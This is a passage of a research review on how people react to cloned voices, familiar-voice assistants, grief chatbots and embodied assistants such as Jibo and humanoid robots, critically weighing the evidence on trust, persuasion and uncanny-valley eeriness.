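Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VoiceMorph*, blended each person's voice with a stranger's to find the point at which people no longer recognised themselves. The 21 participants read two sentences aloud, and software turned each voice into a list of 192 numbers. If *A* is the list for the participant and *B* the list for a stranger of the same gender and similar age, a blend is

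C = (1 − α)A + αB

where α is the stranger's share. With α at 0.25, the voice is three quarters the participant's and one quarter the stranger's. Participants heard blends in steps of one per cent, mixed in random order with their real recordings and the stranger's, and rated from 1 to 7 how much each clip sounded like them.

On average, the ratings dropped below the midpoint of 4 when the stranger's share reached about 35 per cent. Older people stopped recognising themselves only at a larger share, although that finding comes from 17 people and only just reached statistical significance.

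The 35 per cent threshold probably reflects the software as much as the listeners, and better software might well move it. Participants gave their real recordings an average of 6.74 but gave clones of their own voices, with no stranger mixed in, only 4.36, so ratings had fallen most of the way to the midpoint before any blending. The artificial clips lasted about eight seconds, while participants had taken ten to read the same sentences, and three people thought they heard themselves with a British accent. An automatic measure of sound quality also scored the pure clones at about 2 out of 5, the lowest of all the blends.

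Participants took longest to judge the pure clones, at 1.24 seconds compared with 0.85 for their real recordings, but the difference was not statistically reliable once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. A reliable difference would fit a theory that connects unease with ambiguity, since people may be unsure whether a cloned voice is their own.

Shimizu and colleagues describe discomfort with the manipulated voice clones as universal, but they relied on interviews rather than a scale, and the remarks they quote are milder than that. One participant said that "nobody really likes to hear their voice", which applies to any recording, and felt a little self-conscious because the altered voices were not how they really sounded. The interviewers had also asked whether there were moments of discomfort, amusement or curiosity, which may have prompted participants to mention discomfort.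 People seem to have found the experience awkward, but it is less clear that they found it creepy.

### Sounding a little like the listener

Hyun and her colleagues found that selling to people in a voice similar to their own may be effective, even if people cringe at recordings of themselves. They measured timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices speaking at the same pitch and volume, and used the kind of software that identifies speakers to calculate how similar two voices were.

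*AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (University of Cincinnati, 2026) describes how researchers studied more than 7,000 pitches from *Shark Tank*, a television programme on which entrepreneurs ask investors for money. Pitches did better when the entrepreneur's voice resembled the investor's. The researchers then looked at more than 2,000 campaigns on the fundraising site Kickstarter. They had no recordings of potential backers, so they measured how close each fundraiser's voice was to an average one, on the theory that an average voice sounds familiar to most people. Campaigns did better when the fundraiser's voice was closer to the average.

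Investors may back people with similar voices for other reasons, such as a shared region or class, so the team also ran four experiments in which people listened to advertisements. Listeners put more trust in voices that resembled their own. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for gender and pitch.

Hyun explains the contrast with cringing by saying that the resemblance is a subtle cue. People hear something vaguely familiar and take it as a sign that the speaker is safe, without thinking about why. She adds that similarity matters most when listeners have little other information. None of the artificial voices in her experiments sounded exactly like the participant, and she suspects that a closer copy could be creepy. She told Nautilus that an "uncanny valley effect" might also appear if consumers learned that companies were deliberately using familiar voices to persuade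 them.

This is a conjecture, and it combines two worries. An exact copy could be creepy because listeners recognise themselves. Learning about the company's plan could be creepy however good the copy was, because listeners would know that somebody had sampled their voice and used it against them. Mori's curve doesn't apply to the second case, which is closer to the deception covered in Phinnemore's questionnaire. Hyun's experiments measured trust and persuasion, so they can't show whether either worry is justified.

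An experiment with a robot is closer to the first case. Kuch and colleagues had 50 people talk to a lifelike android head on a table, which played a colleague helping to prepare a meeting. Each person had the same scripted conversation three times, once with the head speaking in a clone of the participant's own voice, once in a voice that other researchers had designed to suit its looks, and once in a very different voice, usually one that sounded like the other sex. Participants read five sentences aloud at the start, but the researchers told them only that the recording would help to "prepare the interaction".

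| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Clone of own voice | Voice designed for the robot | Very different voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likability | 3.61 | 3.57 | 3.18 |
| Familiarity | 2.70 | 2.66 | 2.31 |
| How humanlike the robot seemed | 2.52 | 2.51 | 2.59 |
| How well the voice suited the robot | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.26 |

People liked the robot significantly more with the clone than with the very different voice. Resemblance may have had little to do with this, because the different voices came from other software, their makers had chosen them to sound strongly male or female, and many participants called them unnatural or monotonous. People liked the robot just as much with the designed voice, which is a fairer comparison. But they thought the clone suited the robot's appearance less well than the designed voice did, so the resemblance may have made up for the worse fit.

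Only five people recognised whose voice it was without a prompt. After the researchers revealed that one of the three voices was a clone, 38 picked the right one, though the choice was made easier because one of the other two voices usually belonged to the wrong sex. One of the few who recognised the clone unprompted wrote that it was very familiar "but also a bit eerie". Kuch and colleagues did not measure eeriness, and one comment is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that a resemblance is pleasant until the listener works out what it is.

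Related evidence comes from the investment game, in which a player decides whether to entrust money to a partner who may not return a fair share. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray found that people trusted a talking AI partner significantly more when it used a clone of their own voice. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, the effect was the same whether or not participants knew that the partner was a bot, so it does not depend on mistaking the bot for a person. But people can know that their partner is a bot without knowing that it has copied their voice, and the copying is what Hyun expects to bother people.

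### A friend on the speaker

People have no trouble with recordings of their friends, because they have always heard their friends' voices through the air. They normally hear their own voice partly through the skull, so a recording of it sounds wrong to them. A friend's voice also belongs to someone else, who could be speaking from another room or on the telephone.

Chan, Gunasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *KinVoices*, came closest to asking whether a familiar voice would make an assistant less creepy. They surveyed and interviewed 25 people about assistants that spoke in the synthesised voices of friends and relatives. The participants found these voices more engaging, more persuasive and safer than the usual assistant voices, but also eerier.

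If the team had measured only persuasion and safety, the familiar voices would have looked like a clear improvement. Hyun's experiments, the investment game and the robot study all measured outcomes like these, so any of them could have missed a rise in eeriness.

It is also surprising that the voices seemed both safer and eerier. If unease is a response to a possible threat, people who feel safer should feel less of it. Perhaps people meant something narrower by "safer", such as being confident that a relative's voice would not give bad advice. Or some people may have felt reassured and others unnerved, which would be hard to tell with only 25 people. The strangeness may also have had nothing to do with danger. A user can be sure that a reminder to take her pills is harmless and still find it strange to hear it in her brother's voice while he is at work.

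Chan's team then tested a working version, built on Alexa, in three households for two weeks. Users set reminders, and the device read them back in a relative's or friend's voice. The team was trying to learn what people would want from such a system and what could go wrong with it, so the trial can't show whether the eeriness wore off.

The imitations may have been part of the problem, since the team did this work in 2021, when cloning was cruder. In *Perception and social evaluation of cloned and recorded voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) tested how much the quality of a clone matters to people who know the speaker. They recorded and cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Forty-seven of these people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and their friend's for trustworthiness, attractiveness, competence and dominance. Another 47 people, who knew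 none of the speakers, rated the same voices.

People who knew the speaker found the voice clones less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or at best about equal. But strangers tended to prefer the clones. Rosi and colleagues suggest that cloning software makes accents and speaking styles more alike, which brings a voice closer to what most people like to hear. For example, a clone that softens a strong Glaswegian accent might please a stranger in London but sound wrong to the speaker's flatmate.

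Both groups heard the same audio, so the difference must have come at least partly from what listeners already knew about the speaker. Lavan's listeners, who rated artificial voices as slightly more trustworthy than real ones, were also hearing strangers. Their reactions may not predict well how somebody would respond to a clone of a husband's or daughter's voice.

People who knew the speaker rated a clone higher on all four traits when they thought it sounded more like the original, whether the voice was their friend's or their own. As with the filtered recordings in Tokyo, there was no sign that a close copy was worse than a loose one. This mildly suggests that better software would help a familiar assistant, but listeners may also judge a clone a better likeness because they like it. None of the four traits measured creepiness, and Chan's participants found familiar voices both persuasive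 and eerie, so a friend's clone could be rated trustworthy and still unsettle people.

People generally preferred their friend's voice to their own, as expected from the Tokyo results. If an assistant must sound like someone the user knows, it should not use the user's own voice.

Fenfen Zhu and Ben Choi have planned two laboratory experiments that would test transference more directly. The first, described in *When Intelligent Agents Sound Like My Friend* (Zhu and Choi, 2025), would study how a voice cloned from someone close to the user changes what the user thinks of the assistant and does afterwards. In the second, described in *Speaking Like Someone You Know* (Zhu and Choi, 2025), people would solve anagrams with help from either a familiar voice or a generic one. This experiment would measure feelings of closeness and performance on the task, and test whether the results depend on the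 emotional bond with the person whose voice is used, the need for interaction or attitudes to AI. Neither proposal reports results or mentions eeriness.

### The lecturer and the content creators

Most people also know the voices of many people who aren't their friends, such as teachers, newsreaders and people they watch online. A company could license one of these voices for millions of customers at once, which it can't do with the voice of a friend or relative.

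*What Happens When a Virtual Character Speaks With the Cloned Voice* (Kuch, Withanage Don and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's opinion of a real person carries over to an animated character with that person's voice. In a small first study, 17 students from one lecturer's course rated the lecturer's personality, likeability and competence from memory. They then watched clips of about 15 seconds in which a character spoke in a clone of either the lecturer's voice or a stranger's, and rated the character in the same way. The character looked the same and said the same things each time.

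For each trait, the researchers took the difference between the two ratings, ignoring which was higher:

D = |rating of the person − rating of the character|

Suppose a student gives the lecturer 6 out of 7 for likability, the character with the lecturer's voice 5, and the character with a stranger's voice 3. The characters' distances from the lecturer are 1 and 3, so the familiar voice has brought the character closer to the lecturer. The distance doesn't show whether this change is welcome. If the student strongly disliked the lecturer, a smaller distance would mean that the character had become less likable.

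The lecturer's voice reduced the distance for likability and agreeableness, but not significantly for competence or the other four personality traits. In written comments, students described the character with the lecturer's voice as competent but emotionally restrained, and were more negative about the one with the stranger's voice. Many said the clips were too short to judge anyone's personality.

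For the second study, the researchers recruited followers of two content creators, used longer clips and better cloning software, and added trust to the ratings. They also registered their predictions in advance. Of the 208 people who started, 65 finished and passed the checks, which included questions to confirm that they knew the creator. The earlier results for likability and agreeableness did not replicate. The familiar voice reduced the distance only for extraversion, and it had no significant effect on trust or competence.

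That single result could be luck. Eight independent tests at the usual threshold will produce at least one false positive about a third of the time. Kuch and colleagues offer a more substantial explanation, that listeners can hear extraversion in a voice more easily than most traits. Even so, a familiar voice clearly did not give the character the creator's personality.

The followers' comments are more informative about unease. With the familiar clone, people mainly remarked on how much it sounded like the creator. They complained about the character's stiff face and artificial voice in both versions, and slightly more of them called the stranger's voice natural than the familiar one. They were also a little more likely to say that the voice didn't match the face when they knew the voice, which makes sense because followers know what the creator looks like. Some said that the familiar voice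 slightly softened their bad impressions but didn't reverse them.

The researchers suggest that the character may have been too crude for the voice to make much difference. A celebrity's voice might work better on an ordinary smart speaker, which has no face to clash with it, or listeners might miss the right face even more. The researchers collected ratings of personality, liking, competence and trust, but they did not measure creepiness, and a smaller distance between two personality ratings doesn't show that people found the assistant less creepy.

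### The voices of the dead

In 2022 Amazon demonstrated a way for Alexa to imitate the voices of people's friends and relatives, living or dead, from recordings. The example of a dead grandmother caught the public's attention. We Got This Covered's *In a Step Towards Dystopia, Amazon's Alexa Now Imitates Dead Grandmas* begged for "no more ghost stories", warned that this was how you get Terminators, and compared Amazon's video to the opening of a horror film.

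An entertainment site's jokes about a demonstration are weak evidence of how a bereaved family would feel, because the writer was reacting to the idea of somebody else's grandmother and mocking headlines attract readers. Still, an assistant that speaks as a dead grandmother is a good example of what might make a familiar voice disturbing. A brother's voice on the speaker is strange because he is at work, but he could have recorded the message, while a dead grandmother could not. Many people treasure an old voicemail from someone who has died, which suggests that the sound of the voice isn't the difficulty. The difficulty may be that the assistant would make her say things she never said.

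People who tried talking to an imitation of someone they had lost felt much more positive about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Chat With an A.I. 'Ghost' of a Deceased Loved One?* describes a University of Colorado Boulder study published in June 2026. Sixteen bereaved volunteers described the dead person's character and way of communicating, then exchanged messages with two chatbots for about 20 minutes each. One chatbot wrote as the dead person, with lines such as "I remember when we went to the beach together," and the other wrote about the person in the third person.

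The volunteers were "largely positive". The first bot tended to create a feeling of closeness, while the second encouraged them to remember and reflect. One woman who had lost her mother said it gave her closure she had badly needed, and that she could see and feel her mother. Jack Manning, one of the researchers, who lost his sister when he was 11, had been sceptical of such bots at first.

The volunteers worried mostly about what might happen later. Some feared that they would come to depend on the bot or that it would make their grief more complicated. They also expected to feel uncomfortable if a conversation seemed socially or ethically out of place.

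All sixteen participants had volunteered and were open to the idea, so people who would have found it ghoulish had probably stayed away. A researcher read each reply before passing it on. The bots could not start a conversation, so the volunteers chose when to talk to them, much as someone chooses when to reread old letters. Hearing Alexa announce the weather in a dead mother's voice would be a different experience, especially if it spoke unprompted.

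Their reactions to particular words suggest how much that matters. Invented facts about the dead person didn't seem to spoil the experience, but people were put off by a "champ" or "sweetie" that the person would never have used. Jed Brubaker, another of the researchers, said that slang or a regional word that a grandmother really used was extremely powerful. Emery's sign-off was the same kind of detail, but Emery's owner hadn't asked for it, whereas the volunteers in Colorado had themselves described how the dead person talked.

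The bots only wrote text, so the study can't show how people would react to the voice. Text may be easier to get right, because a granddaughter who reads a message from her grandmother can imagine it in the voice and accent she remembers. A speaking assistant would have to produce that accent, and the people in the study by Rosi and colleagues were hardest on clones that didn't sound enough like the person they knew.

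## Does giving the assistant a body reduce the unease?

Giving a voice assistant a robot body seems an obvious way to make it less creepy. A head that turns towards people should help those who dislike not knowing what Alexa is attending to. A more human body should also help those who dislike hearing a human voice from a loudspeaker, at least until the body becomes lifelike enough to be uncanny itself.

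Several teams have given an assistant a body and asked people what they thought of it. The body sometimes made people like and trust the assistant more, and sometimes made no difference. Most of the teams asked about trust, liking or usefulness, so whether a body makes an assistant less creepy is harder to say. Much of the evidence on eeriness comes from pictures of robots and from animated characters, and it suggests that a very humanlike body can increase the unease.

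### Four kinds of body

The objects in these experiments have little in common, and a result for one kind of body may not hold for another.

- A moving device with no face might be a speaker with a part that turns when someone calls it. The movement can show that the device has heard, and nothing about it imitates a person.
- An animal-like or toy-like robot can look at people, but nobody would mistake it for one. Jibo, a table-top robot 11 inches tall with a screen for a face, is an example. Mori would have put it on the first rise of his curve, where he advised designers to stop.
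- A near-human robot has a realistic face and body. If Mori was right, this is the riskiest kind.
- A figure on a screen can be anything from a cartoon to a photorealistic person. It can be as humanlike as a robot, but it can't follow anyone into the bedroom.

### A companion from *Black Mirror*

In a 2022 experiment, communication researchers in Ohio and Florida compared a near-human robot with a voice on the phone, using edited clips from *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong. In the edited story, a concerned friend signs up a lonely woman called Martha for an AI companion called Ash. Everyone watched the same first three minutes, in which Martha chats with Ash by text beside a photograph of him. One group then watched her speak to him on a mobile phone, while the other watched her meet him as a robot that looks just like a man.

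The team started with 242 responses from students at a large American university. It removed 76 from people who had taken part more than once, 41 from people who had seen the series, 17 from people who answered incorrectly when asked whether Ash had a body, and two from people who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 106 students, 60 had watched Ash as a voice and 46 as a robot.

The students rated from 1 to 7 how useful a companion like Ash would be to lonely people, and how willing they would be to recommend it to them. The body made no significant difference to either rating. The test statistic, F, compares the difference between the groups with the variation inside them, and it should be around 1 if the body does nothing. For usefulness, F(1,103) was 0.58, and for willingness to recommend it was 0.66. (The numbers in brackets depend on how many groups and participants there were.)

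The researchers also measured social presence, using pairs of words such as "remote" and "immediate". Among students who had only heard Ash, those who felt his presence more strongly thought he would be more useful and were more willing to recommend him. Social presence made no difference among those who had seen the robot.

These two findings are compatible. The body made no difference on average, which means it had no main effect. But the effect of social presence depended on whether the assistant had a body, which statisticians call an interaction.

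Suppose everyone who saw the robot rated its usefulness 5, however present Ash seemed, while people who heard the voice rated its usefulness 4.46 if they rated his presence 3, 5 if they rated it 4, and 5.54 if they rated it 5. If presence averages 4, the robot and the voice both average 5 for usefulness, so there is no main effect. But each extra point of presence raises the voice's rating by 0.54 and leaves the robot's unchanged, which is an interaction. The researchers estimated this difference in the effect of presence at b = .54 for usefulness and b = .59 for willingness to recommend.

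The second estimate only just reached statistical significance. The experiment varied Ash's body, not how present he seemed, so social presence may not be what made him seem useful. A student who liked Ash's voice could have rated him highly on both presence and usefulness, though that wouldn't explain why the same pattern didn't appear with the robot.

The researchers did not ask anyone how creepy Ash was. The publicised claim that robots are creepier than voices was their guess at why presence made no difference once Ash had a body. They also suggested that students who only heard Ash had imagined him flatteringly. This is plausible, but every student had already seen his photograph, so even those who only heard him had a face to put to the voice, which Alexa's users do not.

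The clips are also a poor test of the uncanny valley, because a human actor plays the near-human robot, Ash. Viewers saw an ordinary face that moved normally, so they could find Ash strange only because of how he behaved or because they knew he was supposed to be a robot. The plots also differed after the first three minutes, so even a clear preference for the voice could have come from the story.

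### Families meet Jibo

A real robot, Jibo, did much better at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Speed Dating with Voice User Interfaces*, by Anastasia Ostrowski and colleagues, describes three studies in which 34 families tried Jibo and two other devices. The 92 participants were aged 4 to 69.

| Study | Families (people) | Devices beside Jibo | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 (29) | Amazon Echo, Google Home | Nothing; all had their usual settings |
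| 2 | 11 (30) | Amazon Echo, Google Home | The Echo answered to "Amazon", and families heard about each manufacturer |
| 3 | 12 (33) | Echo Show, Echo Spot | The Spot had a motorised flag on top |

The devices stood side by side on a table. Each family did 24 tasks, such as asking for the weather or finding out what a device thought about something, and chose which device to ask. Afterwards, people described each device's personality by placing a sticker for it on a scale from "no, no, no" to "yes, yes, yes". They also ranked the devices on statements about trust, companionship, competence and emotional engagement.

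Jibo came first on all four in every study, and families turned to it significantly more often than to either of the other devices. In the third study, the researchers reviewed 1,711 exchanges on video, each lasting about seven seconds. People smiled and laughed more around Jibo, glanced at each other, and had more private conversations. Jibo was also the only device that anyone defended to the rest of the family.

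People also agreed more strongly that Jibo was "always learning about me" and "anxiously wanting to engage with me". Both sound like complaints from the creepiness questionnaire by Phinnemore's team, which treats excessive data collection as a sign of creepiness. Yet families trusted Jibo more than the speakers. They may have found its apparent curiosity charming, or some may have trusted it while finding it a little creepy, but Ostrowski and colleagues didn't ask about this.

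It is also unclear how much of Jibo's success was due to its body. Jibo turns towards people and swivels as it talks, but it has its own voice and a chattier personality than Alexa. The researchers acknowledge that they compared whole devices because they could not change one feature of a commercial product at a time.

Their second study shows that people's opinions of an assistant can differ a good deal even when its body is the same. People found the Echo that answered to "Amazon" less trustworthy, less competent and less emotionally engaging than the identical Echo that answered to "Alexa" in the first study. Different families took part in each study, so some of the difference may be chance. The name may also have reminded people that Amazon was involved in the conversation.

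Cynthia Breazeal, the senior researcher on the project, helped develop Jibo, according to MIT News' *Hey, Alexa! Are you trustworthy?* Three studies with the same result are more convincing than one, but all three came from the same laboratory, so it would be useful for another team to repeat them.

### A flag on a speaker

The Echo Spot in the third study moved but had no face. Its flag turned continuously and sped up when someone said "Alexa", to signal that the device was paying attention. In the paper, the Spot scored significantly higher than the Echo Show, which didn't move, on emotional engagement, trust, companionship and competence. MIT News, however, reports that people found the Spot no more engaging than the Show.

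The flag may not have caused the difference. The Spot answered to "Alexa" and the Show to "Computer", and in the second study ratings changed a lot when the name changed. The two screens also had different shapes.

If people are uneasy because they don't know what a speaker is listening to, the flag solves only part of the problem. It shows that the device has detected its name, much as the ring of light on an Echo does, but not what the device will do next. A flag that sped up in an empty room would probably be alarming. The researchers did not ask whether the flag made the Spot more or less creepy.

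### A box with eyes and arms

In *The Effect of Embodied Anthropomorphism of Personal Assistants on User Perceptions*, Schneiders, Papachristos and van Berkel (2021) designed and 3D-printed three versions of a fictional assistant called FiPA. All three had the same voice, which avoided the main complication with Jibo, and the same height, material and number of lights. The first was a plain box that reminded people of a WiFi router. The second used its lights to suggest a face. One person described the third as a "box with eyes and cute tiny little arms".

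In a preliminary survey, 26 people rated how humanlike each version looked in still pictures, on a scale from 1 to 9. The plain box averaged 1.38, the one with a simple face 5.54, and the one with arms 7.73. Such ratings depend on what people are comparing, since nobody would place the box with arms beside a near-human robot on Mori's graph.

In the main experiment, 150 people each watched six short videos of one version. The soundtrack was the same in every version. FiPA carried out the request in three of the videos and failed in the other three. In one failure, a woman asks for her breakfast playlist and gets breakdance music. When she objects, FiPA asks whether she wants to order breakfast.

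The version with arms scored highest for likeability, at 3.99 out of 5, followed closely by the plain box at 3.91 and then the version with only a simple face at 3.65. Ratings of intelligence and practical qualities followed the same order. The only significant differences were between the two versions with faces, so there was no clear evidence that people preferred either of them to the plain box.

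The middle version, a box with lights for eyes, did worst. If formlessness were the main problem, the plain box should have come last. Schneiders and colleagues raise the possibility of an uncanny valley for assistants, but the box with eyes isn't humanlike enough to fall into Mori's valley, and one viewer called it "fairly machine-like and inhuman". A simpler explanation is that people disliked that particular design. The researchers did not measure eeriness, so their ratings can't show which explanation is right.

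They also checked whether people judge a more humanlike assistant more harshly when it makes a mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100, the version with arms averaged 86 in the successful videos and 46.6 in the failures, compared with 83.8 and 52.9 for the plain box. The gap was larger for the version with arms, but not significantly so. It would be worth repeating the test with a fault like the laughter of 2018, since a misheard playlist is annoying but few people would call it creepy.

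### Someone to switch on the lamp

Kim, Boelling and colleagues (2018), in *Does a Digital Assistant Need a Body?*, instead gave their assistant a virtual body using augmented reality, which adds computer graphics to a person's view of the real room. One version of the assistant was only a voice, another was a human figure that stood in one place and gestured as it spoke, and in a third the figure could also move around the room. The tasks included turning on a real floor lamp.

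Kim and colleagues report that when the assistant had a body, people were more confident that it could do such things, felt its social presence more strongly, and trusted it more. In *Seeing is Believing*, Haesler, Kim and colleagues then gave Alexa itself a three-dimensional figure, again to study trust.

A visible figure has the advantage of showing what the assistant is doing. Someone who watches it cross the room to the lamp can guess what is about to happen, while an Echo owner can only rely on what the device says. If creepiness comes from uncertainty, that ought to help. But some people might find a strange figure walking around their living room worse than a voice. Higher social presence doesn't rule this out, because people can feel strongly that someone is in the room and still not want them there.

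*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, a systematic review of research on eeriness and trust (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025), describes more direct evidence from a 2020 experiment. Stein and colleagues showed 134 people an assistant with either a humanlike figure or only a text interface, and told them it ran on either a simple algorithm or a complex AI.

The assistant was notably eerier when it had a humanlike body and ran on a simple algorithm. Perhaps the body led people to expect more than the software could do. Gray and Wegner's theory doesn't explain the result well, because people probably wouldn't credit a simple algorithm with more feelings than a complex AI.

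People nevertheless rated the humanlike assistants as more useful, and they were no less interested in using them again. An assistant can become eerier and more useful at once, so the ratings of usefulness and willingness to recommend in the *Black Mirror* experiment can't replace a question about creepiness.

Stein's team showed that adding a body can increase eeriness. But they compared a figure with text, not with a voice, so we can't predict from their experiment what would happen if Amazon put a face on the Echo.

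### Which faces on a screen are eerie?

How a figure looks and moves also affects how eerie it seems. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Dai and MacDorman (2021) in which 441 people had an online consultation with a virtual doctor. They rated a 3D-animated doctor as eerier than either a cartoon or a real person. In an earlier experiment by Qiao and Eglin (2011), 34 people watched a computer-generated head, which seemed eerier with facial expressions and less eerie with head movements. A head that moved without facial expressions would have been the least eerie, and Jibo behaves roughly like that.

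Giving an assistant a familiar face can increase the unease. Weisman and Peña (2021) found that a talking head seemed eerier to people when it had their own face, and this eeriness lowered their trust in messages written by an AI. People usually recognise their own face at once, so a company could hardly use it as a subtle cue, though it might use a clone of their voice that way.

The display may also matter. Mal and colleagues (2024) found that people rated realistic virtual humans as eerier than abstract ones on an ordinary screen, but found no significant difference in virtual reality. Only 26 people were in the virtual reality group, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

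### When the face and the voice don't match

These experiments mostly test whether a body is too human or not human enough. People may also mind when the parts don't fit together. In 2011, Mitchell and colleagues tested this with videos of a robot and a human, each speaking in either a human or a synthetic voice. People found the human with a synthetic voice and the robot with a human voice eerier than the matched pairs.

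*A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, by Kätsyri and colleagues (2015), reached a similar conclusion about faces. An uncanny valley can appear when a face combines features with different degrees of realism, such as artificial eyes on a lifelike face, or has unusual features, such as very large eyes on an otherwise human face. Making something more humanlike doesn't always produce one.

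The review found no support for the idea that people dislike a face because they can't decide whether it is human. This doesn't count against McAndrew and Koehnke's theory, because a person can be unsure whether a face is real without seeing it as a possible threat.

Higgins, Zibrek and colleagues (2022) gave a photorealistic virtual character either a natural or a synthetic voice. People found the natural voice more appealing and more consistent with the character's appearance. A company that spends heavily on making an avatar look realistic may therefore be wasting its money if the avatar's voice sounds synthetic.

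It is now easy to give an assistant a lifelike voice, but still hard to give it a lifelike body. If a mismatch between voice and body disturbs people, a modern voice could make a mechanical robot more disturbing. Carolus and Wienrich's argument about conflicting cues implies that the same voice should also be disturbing when it comes from an ordinary loudspeaker.

### Otto, the travel assistant

Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, came closest to testing this with an assistant. They made a three-minute video in which a woman plans a holiday with Otto, who is either a speaker with a ring of lights or a humanoid robot called Epi, whose eyes and mouth light up. Otto had one of four male voices:

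- the ordinary text-to-speech voice on a Mac;
- a more advanced AI voice;
- a recording of a real man;
- the same recording, distorted to sound robotic.

Pairing each of the two bodies with each of the four voices gave eight videos. Each of the 785 participants in the final sample watched one. The words were the same in every video, and Otto always completed the booking.

Giving Otto a body made no significant difference to how much people trusted him or how likeable, intelligent or safe he seemed. The voice mattered more. The Mac voice was less likeable than both the AI voice and the real man's voice, and seemed less safe than the AI voice. The distorted voice was the least likeable, and 32 people complained that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant, so the researchers left it out of their main results.

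The researchers found no interaction between body and voice for any of their ratings. More human voices were generally better received, whichever body they came from. If a mismatch between body and voice were the problem, a human voice should have improved Epi's ratings more than the speaker's, because it suits a humanoid robot better.

People even rated the speaker as slightly more humanlike than the robot, Epi. Haresamudram and colleagues suggest that Epi's body raised expectations it could not meet, while a speaker that books a hotel does about what people expect. Listeners may also have imagined a body for the speaker. Schreibelmayr and Mara found that people who hear a more human voice imagine a more human body, and an imagined man may well be more convincing than Epi, which has a plastic head with lights in its mouth.

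People liked a real man's voice as much from a plain speaker as from a robot. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people dislike hearing a human voice from a loudspeaker, since the real voice and plain speaker should have been the worst mismatch.

Haresamudram's experiment doesn't overturn what Mitchell's team found, because the two experiments measured different things. Mitchell's team asked people about eeriness. The closest measure Haresamudram's team used was a three-item scale of perceived safety, on which people rated, among other things, whether they felt anxious or relaxed. The items were only moderately consistent with one another, and participants had little reason to feel anxious while watching a stranger book a holiday. Mitchell's team also used a real human face, while Epi is plainly a machine. A voice may have to match a nearly human face much more closely than a toy's.

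The body did matter in at least one comparison of this kind. Haresamudram's team cite a workplace experiment in which trust differed between a robot called Furhat and a smart speaker. A projector inside Furhat's head casts an animated face onto a mask, so the robot looks much more like a person than Epi does.

### How much do the experiments on eeriness prove?

Alipour and colleagues narrowed 641 search results to 53 studies that dealt with both the uncanny valley and trust or something close to it. Of these, 25 included robots, 21 included virtual characters, and only two used a voice on its own.

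Some of these studies are good evidence that near-human robots are eerie. In experiments by Mathur and Reichling (2016), people who saw pictures of robot faces found the almost human ones less likeable than those that were more mechanical or more human, and entrusted less money to them in an investment game. Jung and colleagues (2021) showed 505 people pictures of five increasingly humanlike robots, and the almost human one made them the most uneasy.

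Age may change the result. Tu and colleagues (2020) had 255 adults rate pictures of robot faces. Adults under 60 liked the faces less as they became nearly human. Those aged 60 to 87 showed no such dip and preferred the more human faces. The *Black Mirror* students were under 25 on average, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how older people would react, a group companies often hope to sell companion robots to.

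The review can't show how often a humanlike body is eerie, because its selection criteria make the uncanny valley look common. It included studies that compared two or more agents only if people had reacted as the uncanny valley predicts, and studies of a single agent only if people had found it surprisingly eerie or unlikeable. Even so, seven of the 53 studies reported no uncanny valley.

The review is more useful for judging whether trust can serve as a measure of eeriness. Of the 41 studies that tested the link, 17 found that eeriness directly affected trust or a related outcome, 24 found an effect that was indirect or depended on something else, such as the robot's job or the person's age, and 10 found no effect. (Some studies appear in more than one group.) Trust and eeriness are therefore connected, but too loosely to conclude from families' trust in Jibo that it wasn't creepy.

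The methods were often weak. In about four-fifths of the studies, people only looked at pictures, watched videos or read transcripts, and just seven studies used a robot physically in the room. Fourteen had fewer than 50 participants. Nineteen compared only a narrow range of agents, often two, and two points are not enough to trace Mori's curve.

People may also judge a robot more harshly from pictures than when they first meet it. Paetzel-Prüsmann and Castellano (2019) gave a Furhat robot a face designed to be uncanny. Their 48 participants felt less discomfort once the robot had introduced itself, and the highest discomfort rating any of them gave was only 3.43 out of 7.

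Videos that show an assistant behaving well may understate the unease it would cause in person. The people who watched Ash, FiPA and Otto were never in a room with them. A robot takes up space, may be standing in the hall when its owner gets up at night, and can turn its head when nobody has called it. Viewers can't judge how it would feel to live with that from a three-minute video on a laptop.

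### Which body would help?

Someone who finds an Echo creepy and wants to replace it with a robot would do best to choose a small, plainly artificial one. Families at MIT liked and trusted Jibo, and a toy-like robot avoids the features that people find eeriest, such as an almost human face. But the evidence for such a robot mostly shows that people like it, not that it is less creepy than a speaker. When researchers kept the voice the same, a plain box did about as well as one with a face and arms, and a speaker did about as well as a humanoid robot. Jibo's advantage may have come largely from how it behaved.

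A near-human robot is the worst choice, at least for people under 60. A realistic figure on a screen carries some of the same risk, especially if its face moves badly or its voice doesn't suit it. A cartoon is safer, but this evidence doesn't show that it is less creepy than a voice alone, because the experiments on virtual faces mostly compared one face with another.

The gap in the evidence is simpler for toy-like robots and for moving devices with no face, because neither Ostrowski's team nor Schneiders's asked people how creepy or eerie their devices were. Haresamudram's team made the right comparison for a humanoid robot by playing the same voices through the robot and a speaker. They could have filled much of the gap by also playing one unexplained laugh and asking people to rate creepiness.

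## Does the unease fade when people live with a speaker or companion robot?

Most people in the experiments described so far met an assistant only once, often in a video. Someone who finds a robot strange after three minutes might get used to it within days. Two research teams had people meet the same robot three times, and both found that the unease lessened. It is much less clear whether unease with a talking speaker fades over months at home, partly because the people it bothers most can unplug it before researchers ask them again.

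### Why first impressions may mislead

*Persistence of the uncanny valley* (Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues, 2015) reviews the psychology of familiarity and mentions the idea that new things make people uncertain and wary until they turn out to be harmless. This is close to McAndrew and Koehnke's theory, and it implies that a speaker should become a little less creepy with each evening that nothing odd happens. Owners also learn how a device behaves, so a light or a whirring motor no longer puzzles them.

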